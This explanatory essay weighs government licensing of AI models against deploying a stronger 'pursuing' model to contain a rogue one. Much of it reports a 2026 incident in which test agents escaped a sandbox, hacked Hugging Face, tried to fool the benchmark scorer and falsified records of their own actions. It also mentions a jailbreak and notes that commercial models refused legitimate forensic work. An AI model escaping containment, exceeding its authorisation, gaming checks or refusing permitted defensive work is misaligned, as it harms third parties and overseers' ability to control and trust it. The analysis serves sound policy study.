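# Restricting AI access to government-approved models, and using a stronger model to contain a dangerous one

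## The two proposals and the incidents behind them

Approved-only access and escalation are two emergency measures that a government could take after a dangerous AI incident. Under approved-only access, the public may use only AI models that the government has examined and cleared. Under escalation, the government deploys a more capable model, called the pursuing model, to find, obstruct or remove the dangerous one.

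The two proposals are easy to confuse because the same incident can prompt calls for both, but a state could adopt either without the other. Approved-only access governs which products people and firms may use. It combines pre-release vetting (government testing of a model before its developer offers it to the public) with a ban on any model that has not passed. Escalation governs which models the authorities may deploy, or ask a company to deploy for them, against a system that is already loose. If both were in force, the most capable model in use would probably be one that the public is not allowed to use.

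Restricting access has a partial precedent. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts how the US government limited new models from the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026. A series of incidents that came to light the following month made the wider debate urgent.

### What it means to lose control of a model

A loss-of-control event occurs when an AI system operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A rogue model is one that causes such an event. A model can be rogue without being malicious or conscious. For example, a model that breaks into a company's servers to pass a badly designed test is rogue. The term does not cover an obedient model that a criminal uses to cause harm, however serious, because the user intended the result.

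Responders can aim for containment or eradication. Containment stops a rogue model from spreading or acting further, even if copies remain. Eradication removes every running or stored copy. The two differ widely because a model is a very large file of numbers (its weights, or trained parameters) that does nothing until a computer runs it. Responders can therefore stop the computers running a model without finding every copy of the file.

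A kill switch is any technical or legal means of halting an AI system quickly. How much it can achieve depends on where the model's weights are and who controls the machines. The easiest case is a model misbehaving on its developer's own servers, because switching off those servers ends the misbehavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild example in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier testing had not caught. The company paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring. OpenAI could stop the model because it owned everything the model ran on, though even an operator in that position has to know which machines to stop.

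Ending an incident is more complicated when the developer runs the agents but the agents act on other people's systems. (An agent is a model that works through a task step by step with tools such as a command line or a browser.) Turning off the developer's computers stops the agents from deciding anything further, but stolen passwords still work, planted programs stay where they are, and copied data remain wherever the agents put them. Each victim therefore has to clean up its own systems.

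A developer cannot shut down a copy of its model's weights running on someone else's hardware. A thief may have taken the weights, or the model may have sent them out itself. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, the developer has released them deliberately. Whoever controls the other hardware could stop the copy, so a single switch might still suffice if there is only one copy and the authorities can find its holder. Neither condition is likely to hold for a popular open-weight model.

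A model that spreads by itself would be even harder to stop, because it would copy its weights to new machines and run there. It would resemble a botnet, a network of compromised computers controlled together without their owners' consent, but it would not need a human to control it. Switching off one operator's computers would remove only one host. University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) raises the possibility that escaped agents could stay active by using various hosts on the internet, but it does so in asking who would be liable for the damage, and it reports no case of this happening. According to their investigators, the breaches of 2026 took place on developers' servers or started from there. This matters for escalation because a model sent to pursue another is most clearly useful when nobody can switch the other one off.

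### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's platform, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets.

The test was ExploitGym, a public benchmark of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the model gets a known software weakness and must write a working attack. It proves the attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. But they all shared an internal package service called Artifactory, through which they could install software.

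One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, though the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal model that OpenAI had not released. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company had trained it for persistence and multi-agent collaboration, among other things.

Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 4 July heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company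 then tightened the service's settings and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this history as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, which seems fair. OpenAI itself concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 8 July agents regained internet access and built a new message board inside the repaired service. In the first post on what became the main board, an agent asked for help with an impossible task. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

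OpenAI (2026) said in its initial disclosure that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. The fullest outside account comes from two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything. But the agents had read the paper behind the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They tried to fool this scorer and hoped that records on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

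On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them to the board. The attack itself began on 11 July, when agents discovered flaws in the platform that let them extract secrets from its servers and then run commands on those servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

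Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues say they do not know why. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face cut off the remaining access. Its forensic timeline covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of it.

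Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion into its systems, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of agents but could not identify the model behind it. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. It had used an open-weight model for the forensic work after commercial models refused. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, after an alert about odd activity in its research systems. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

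Later discussion relies on figures from METR's investigation, published on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent was one run of a model, so these were many copies of a few systems running in parallel. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same round of tests, and most never appeared on the board. Resistance was rare among those that did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

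These counts may be inaccurate. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. AI agents that the investigators call "often-unreliable" did much of the reading, and the datasets missed a small fraction of the activity. Even so, the figure of 700 is unlikely to be ten times too high, and the main facts agree with OpenAI's own report.

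Of the situations above, this was a case of agents running on the machines of their developer, OpenAI, and acting on outside systems. The models put programs, stolen credentials and data on other machines, including a rented one that belonged to another company's customer and served as a launching point. OpenAI could have ended the attack by stopping its own test, but nobody there knew that an attack was under way. The intrusion had ended six days before the alert that led to its discovery.

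The clean-up shows that even a well-placed switch leaves much undone. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the models and disabled 311 software repositories that had carried messages. A day earlier, agents running on a different internal model had used keys left over from the first group's work to regain administrator access, so halting the first model alone would not have blocked access. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, but it then found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July. It moved the weights to restricted storage rather than deleting them, which contained the models but did not eradicate them.

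### Other breaches in 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked into companies. Like OpenAI's models, they reached the internet from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure.

When OpenAI reviewed its logs, it also found that models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter a few outside accounts during other evaluations. OpenAI said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. Further incidents involved the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's testing body) and the security firm Irregular. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described these as separate from the July attack.

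### The quarrel over "rogue"

The word "rogue" spread immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a BBC headline that OpenAI's AI "went rogue". Representative Ted Lieu used the same expression the day after the disclosure, when he introduced a bill to make large AI companies build ways to shut down their systems. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety later wrote of "Rogue AI Agents", while Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) used "loss-of-control incident" instead.

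Critics think the vocabulary flatters the company. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI described its own negligence as proof of its models' power, so that the apology also served as an advertisement. She uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so promotes them. In her account, the incident was an ordinary one in which a firm disabled its safeguards, built its sandbox badly and exposed a third party to harm. She quotes Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, makes much the same argument about the year's breakouts generally, blaming flawed evaluations.

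Others focus mainly on the models' conduct. Dillingham, in *Control Failure*, stresses that nobody told the model to escape. It was pursuing a test score, and escaping helped with that, as more access helps with almost any goal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, takes a position between the two camps. He agrees that OpenAI turned a serious security failure into a publicity opportunity, but he still thinks the behaviour is real and general. In his view, the models did what OpenAI asked in a way that it neither expected nor wanted.

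Klonick was writing on 29 July, four weeks before the detailed reports appeared, and those reports help both sides. The advice from on-call staff, after the alert of 27 June, that the test need not stop supports her, as do the unsolvable tasks and the shared service. So does a later experiment in which OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround its public products. (This is the company's own result, and it has an interest in its products looking safe.)

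Her conclusion that someone simply left the door open is harder to sustain, because the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Some also recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent, which called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and went ahead anyway. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. Whenever the agents gave a reason, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human staff. During training, the agents had increasingly probed for ways around restrictions and were sometimes rewarded for it. A better sandbox would have contained them but would not have removed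 this habit.

The two explanations are compatible. Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not want, explains why they tried. Under the strict definition, the models were rogue on either account. That definition does not require an intent to do damage, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

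The disagreement does affect which remedy looks sensible. Klonick worries that talk of overpowering machines will lead legislators to require kill switches when they should require incident reports, independent audits of testing and liability for harm to third parties. Dillingham, who takes the danger from the models far more seriously, wants continuous expert monitoring inside the companies. Although they disagree about what happened in July, both want oversight of the laboratory where the models behind the attack were running.

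## The case for adopting both measures

No proposal published by early December 2026 appears to combine restricting access to government-approved models with using a stronger model to contain a dangerous one. The two measures have mostly different supporters, some of whom have argued against the other measure. Anyone who wanted both would have to build the case from these supporters' separate arguments.

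Two proposals come close to combining the two measures. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wanted regulation backed by defensive AI systems that could counter a rogue one. But he was wary of licensing because it could concentrate power in a few hands. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the other proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need government approval before deploying an advanced model, and a new federal department could order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most intellectual tasks. It therefore combines approved-only access with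 shutting systems down, which is an alternative to containing them with a stronger model.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force could still propose a joint programme. It has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do about advanced AI. According to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), the force's brief reportedly includes how the government should respond to AI incidents.

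### Five premises

The combined argument needs five premises, and only the last supports both measures.

1. Each release of a capable model multiplies the people who could misuse it or lose control of it. (This supports approved-only access only.)
2. Testing a model before release costs less than recalling it afterwards. (This supports approved-only access only.)
3. A rogue model acts faster than human responders can. (This supports escalation only.)
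4. Finding a rogue model takes at least as much skill as the rogue model has. (This supports escalation only.)
5. A government has the authority to impose both measures and can secure the computing power they need. (This supports both.)

Together, these points suggest that a government should limit who can use dangerous models and keep a stronger model ready for the incidents that happen anyway. Restricting access could also help containment directly by keeping the strongest models out of general use, since the model used for containment needs to be more capable than the dangerous one.

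*Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a similar hope held by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants aligned AIs, which behave as their developers intend, to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. He thinks the current path leads to loss of control instead. His alternative would need a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Any case for adopting both measures that relies on a permanent lead leaves the same problem unsolved.

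The more people can use a dangerous model, the more likely it is that one of them will cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows what share of users would turn a model to catastrophic ends or let it run out of control, but suppose it is one in a million. If users act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.1% with a thousand users and about 63% with a million. (The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for each user and n is the number of users.) Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* similarly argues that once a recipe for a rogue AI is widely available, one or a few genocidal people are enough.

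Some recent evidence supports this premise for misuse. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source platform that uses AI agents to automate hacking. According to its bulletin, quoted in Sunnucks's *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*, criminals and other attackers had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. The evidence about loss of control is weaker. The July attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an internal model, so it did not depend on a model being publicly released.

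The argument that testing a model is easier than recalling it is strongest for open-weight models, since nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it quickly. Testing is also risky, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both escaped from tests. A government that ordered more tests of dangerous skills would create more chances for such escapes, so it would need better-secured facilities than the companies had.

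The evidence for speed is better. The July agents took under 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Intrusions this fast could succeed overnight, before a human team responds.

But the longest delay in July occurred because OpenAI lacked a monitor that could recognise the attack and staff who would act on its warnings, not because human responders were slow. The intrusion had been over for six days when the company started to investigate, and a pursuing model would have been idle until then too. The speed of attacks is therefore a strong reason to detect and cut off suspicious agents automatically, but it is a reason to pursue them only where a cut-off cannot reach them.

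Bengio argues that defenders should match a rogue model's skill because people who face a cleverer opponent need help that is cleverer than they are. He was thinking of future systems, and a weaker model may be enough for some of the work with present ones. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to study the July attack, an example of AI investigating AI that Bomey and Sabin (2026) give in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*. That model was probably worse at hacking than the internal model behind the attack, but the investigators could manage with less skill because they owned the servers, had many of the records and did not need to hide.

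The Hugging Face example complicates the case for adopting both measures, because the best models refused to do the work. If the law had allowed only approved models, and all of them had refused, the company would have had no lawful model to use. One can also accept the premise about skill and still oppose restrictions. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* presents better tools for defenders as the answer to AI-enabled attackers, and warns against heavy-handed regulation.

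That leaves the state's authority and its computing power. Some governments already run approval systems, but in the United States the legal basis for one is unclear. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* complains that the executive can impose significant sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute to limit it, and that nobody knows which agency should judge whether companies have kept their commitments.

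A new law could settle the matter. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks that after the Democratic gains of November 2026, an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin expects would be hard to get without weakening the bill.

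Computing power looks easier to control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that AI chips are physical objects, that few companies can make the best ones, and that most of them are in large data centres. A government could require a licence for each sale, inspect the data centres and have the chips report their location. Knowing where the chips are would help to enforce limits on access. To contain a dangerous model with a stronger one, the authorities would also need chips of their own, or the power to take over someone else's, and a suitable model to run on them.

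### The case for vetting and licensing

The case for licensing predates the incidents of 2026. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues gave three reasons why the most capable models need special rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and ways to enforce compliance, which could include requiring a licence to deploy a model or even to develop one. They treated licensing as an option with drawbacks, including the risk that established companies would capture the regulator.

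Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, endorsed licensing in September 2023. Under their framework, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 was more specific. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced system, and any that deployed one without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill was milder than the framework in one respect, because developers would not have to pass the tests. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

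Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also favour compulsory examination over a licence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote. Their strategy combines deterrence between great powers, economic competition and non-proliferation, by which they mean keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states. To prevent proliferation, they would track chips, protect model weights from theft and make public models resist dangerous requests. They would also forbid releasing the weights of a model with the skill of an expert virologist.

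Their plan would make government testing of safeguards mandatory, partly because much of the knowledge needed to judge weapons risks is classified. They reject licensing because the best safeguards can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, they would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause significant harm. Users would get different levels of access, so a verified virologist could do things that an anonymous customer could not. The plan supports much of the reasoning behind approved-only access, but not a blanket ban on unapproved models.

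Their position fits less well with escalation. They write that if even one powerful system gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control". They want states to prepare cyberattacks on rival states' AI projects, but those projects are in known data centres, so the attackers would not need to find a model that had spread. If they are right about a loose system, a model sent after it would probably arrive too late.

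An earlier proposal called for stricter export controls on chips to keep them from hostile groups. In 2026 the US government used export controls against a leading American AI company. According to the Cato Institute, it had little or no justification for doing so. Controls like those used in 2026 can restrict a model without a licensing law.

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closer to approved-only access than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025. It would require companies to get permission to develop or distribute the models it covers, and the new department would inspect those models before release. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill remains in committee.

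Anthropic has proposed a much weaker check. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes a draft under which registered outside evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. Evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce if they found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. A company could therefore release its model unless the government won in court, whereas under approved-only access it would have to wait for government approval. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, which may be often.

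Several advocates now want to supervise AI laboratories as well as their products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing and for evaluators stationed inside AI companies, on the model of bank supervision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for examiners inside the companies. Under the framework, federal agencies and national laboratories would set and publish hazard levels for AI within six months, each level with its own safeguards. Examiners inside a company could inspect an internal model months before the company proposed to sell it.

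Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* quotes an objection from Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek. He argues that nobody can block models above a capability threshold without a reliable way to measure capability, which does not exist yet. He also suspects American companies of wanting rules that would shut out cheaper Chinese competitors. That suspicion applies mainly to rules the companies write, but his objection about measurement would apply to any approval system, including one the companies opposed.

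### The case for defensive AI

Bengio argues that regulation will sometimes fail. Some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will neglect safety under competitive pressure, and criminals will ignore the law. The rules may also be badly designed or come too late. He considers even a small chance of catastrophe unacceptable, so he wants a "Plan B" of research into AI systems that can defend people against rogue ones.

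Bengio would give this work to a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would pay for most of it without controlling the laboratories, whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. They would share results with one another but keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capability secret, so that a rogue AI or its makers could not learn how to get around the defenses. Bengio also gave a summary of this plan to a US advisory committee.

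Having several laboratories also protects against failures by the defenders themselves. If one laboratory accidentally produced a rogue AI, several good AIs of at least equal ability could oppose it. If one democracy collapsed, the others would still have comparable systems. Bengio admits that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, and that a defensive system could itself go rogue. A government that relied on a single model to pursue a dangerous one would lack this protection, so his proposal gives only limited support to escalation by one state.

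His later work has moved further away from pursuit. In 2023 he already thought that the safest AI would have no agency and would understand the world without acting in it. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing roughly this kind of system. Such a system could block another AI's next action if it judged the action dangerous. It could not chase a rogue model across the internet, because that requires agency.

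By 2026, the idea that AI must defend against AI was common in the industry. Bomey and Sabin report that executives, researchers and security professionals want AI to design restrictions for other models, investigate and stop rogue agents, secure systems and build safer training environments. Part of their reasoning is that people cannot anticipate everything a capable model might try. One executive compared the task to forbidding a teenager to leave home by any door or window, only for the teenager to build a bulldozer and go through the wall.

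The American chipmaker Nvidia has since announced an open-source platform, involving more than 100 other companies, for monitoring and possibly quarantining agents. Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, sells a service that uses AI models to find flaws and recommend fixes. These companies have an obvious interest in the conclusion that the way to deal with AI is to use more AI. An analyst whom Bomey and Sabin quote notes that running security agents beside ordinary ones creates new demand for computing. Still, the products would be useful if the conclusion were true, and the speed of recent intrusions suggests that it is partly true.

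Since Bengio's article, the industry has mostly added tools that watch agents on a customer's own systems and repair those systems. Such a monitor need not be more capable than the agent it watches, since it can see the agent's actions and has permission to stop it. These tools differ considerably from the hunter/killer AI that the think tank RAND has described, which would have to work on other people's machines. Bomey and Sabin add that some security teams are already overwhelmed and that people will still have to set the defenders' goals.

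People can fear fast, capable rogue models without supporting the use of stronger models to contain them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks that a swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and that shutting one down would be harder than it sounds. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. His remedies are transparency, shared standards, international coordination and probably slowing down now. He accepts much of the danger that motivates containment by a stronger model, but he wants to act before a model escapes.

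### The comparison with medicines and aircraft

Medicines and aircraft are natural comparisons for approved-only access, because in most countries a company must get a regulator's approval before it can sell them. Drug companies and aircraft makers know far more about their products than their customers do, they profit from selling early, and other people suffer much of the harm from a mistake. All of this is true of AI developers too, so the comparison is a good argument for making them show someone else that their models are safe.

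Drug approval works less well as a guide to what the regulator should test. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for particular conditions, after trials in patients who have them. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but the approval itself covers a defined use. A general-purpose AI model has no list of uses. The same model may draft a letter, repair a payroll system and look for weaknesses in a power station's software. Hendrycks and colleagues describe such models as grown, not designed, because developers discover many of their abilities only after training. An examiner can check for known dangers, such as help with bioweapons, but cannot run a trial for every use.

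The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a fixed aircraft design, and a manufacturer that makes a major change needs further approval. But an AI model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same, because it also depends on the model's instructions, its tools and the software around it. OpenAI, for example, found that its models were far less prone to attack infrastructure under the conditions of its public products. An examiner who tested only the public product could have correctly judged the models fairly safe in that setting, while another could have correctly judged them dangerous in ExploitGym.

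The regulator could approve a whole configuration, including the tools and instructions, and require a new test after any important change. But the number of configurations grows quickly. Ten features that can each be on or off, such as web access or a command line, give 1,024 combinations, even without counting different prompts. In practice the regulator would have to test a sample that included the most dangerous combinations, and then rely on the developer to stop users from creating others, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do.

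A regulator also learns less from a model passing a test than from a medicine passing a trial, because a model, unlike a pill, can behave differently when it is being tested. The agents in July knew that they were taking a test and tried to fool the scorer. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Open-weight models are also harder to recall than aircraft, though this difference supports vetting. After two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, which was feasible because airliners are large, registered and few. Nobody could ground an open-weight model in the same way. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for such a model than for an aircraft, even if the test is less reliable.

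*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* avoids part of the problem by comparing AI mainly to nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous pathogen should have the safeguards for its biosafety level even if it never sells anything. Unlike a rule about public use, an equivalent rule for AI would have covered OpenAI's internal model in July. But it would govern how securely a company must hold a dangerous model, and a government could adopt it without restricting the public to approved models.

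## The case for wide access to capable models

Opponents of approved lists make their strongest argument about computer security, where attack and defence need the same skills. They say criminals and hostile states will ignore a list, while the engineers who look after hospitals, power stations and widely used software will obey it, so a list takes tools mainly from defenders. No government could examine all these defenders one by one, and many of the flaws they look for are in systems that only they know well. On this view, society is safer when many defenders have capable models than when only a few approved firms do.

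### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

People who hold this view most often cite Hugging Face's response to the July attack. The company was already using language models to separate real warning signs from the daily noise in its security data, and a combination of such signs exposed the intrusion. Its staff then had to search a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruding agents had done, separating the steps that mattered from their many failed actions, which made up the majority.

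The team first tried leading commercial models through their developers' online services. It had to submit real attack commands, malicious code and traces of the channels that the intruders had used to control their programs. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company did not name the models until its second report, on 27 July, which identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

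The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Agents built on the model went through the whole log. They reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched, separated real damage from decoys, and extracted technical traces that defenders can use to recognise the same attack elsewhere. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the attackers' data and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

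The saving from days to hours is Hugging Face's own estimate. It reflects the benefit of using a capable model at all, and the company gave no figure for the effect of the refusals. Its advice was also fairly modest. It told defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that defenders need the same capabilities. He says open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but he has a point about permission, because a company under attack has no time to appeal against a supplier's filter.

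Security professionals had warned of a similar problem in June, when the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with the finding said the jailbreak let the model write proofs of concept, which are programs that show a flaw can be exploited. Attackers can turn these programs into weapons, but defenders use them to confirm that a flaw is real and, later, that the repair works.

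Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Other experts feared that AI companies would now remove abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid punishment.

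### Schneier's argument that controls are futile

The security technologist Bruce Schneier concludes from the July attack that every attempt at control is futile, including limits on who may use a model, export controls, filters on dangerous questions, kill switches and pauses in research. Most of these measures apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run on their own machines.

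Schneier's main premise is that the leading American models have no special capabilities. What an agent can do depends partly on its harness, the software that passes instructions to the model, gives it tools and coordinates its work. Schneier says that a smaller, cheaper model in a better harness can match a leading one. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which used this approach to reproduce the results of Anthropic's Mythos in finding software flaws. He also points to Kimi K3, a free open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which he thinks rivals its American competitors. He estimates that any technical lead American companies still have is only a few months.

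Schneier then argues that controls actively cause harm. American companies restrict their models partly because they fear a government ban, and the restrictions stop defenders and researchers from using the models. The damage could grow as AI writes more of the world's software, because newer models will attack programs that older models wrote. He therefore wants the US government to promise not to ban models with advanced hacking skills, but he says there are no good answers and that regulation would have to be global to work.

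Some of these arguments go too far. A kill switch would have worked in July if anyone had known to use it. Aisle found flaws in software, but that is only part of what those agents did, so it is weak evidence that many other models could have done the same. Even a delay of a few months helps if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the next generation of open models will be able to find.

His two main claims are also in tension. If a cheap model in a good harness is as effective as the best American one, then defenders lose little when an American company refuses to help them, as when Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2. But if defenders need the best models, then those models have an advantage over cheap ones, and restricting them denies that advantage to at least some attackers.

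Given this objection, Schneier's argument is stronger against a ban on unapproved models than against the company filters he complains about. Customers who run into a company's filter can still use another model, whereas a ban would stop law-abiding defenders from turning to GLM-5.2 and would not stop criminals.

### Competition with China and the open-weight letter

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argues that restrictions handicap American companies. After Hugging Face's disclosure, he wrote that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". In June, according to The National, he had already warned that it would be dangerous for the United States to abandon its strategy for winning the AI race.

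His argument about Chinese models applies only to things that those models can already do. It gives no reason to release an American model whose abilities no Chinese model has yet matched, which is the kind of model a government would most want to examine.

In the July attack, an American model hacked an American company and a Chinese model helped with the defence, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out. A policy that treated all American AI as good for American security and all Chinese AI as bad would have been wrong about both models. The example is relevant to a debate among officials in Washington that month, reported by Fortune (2026), over whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

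On 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter defending open-weight models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

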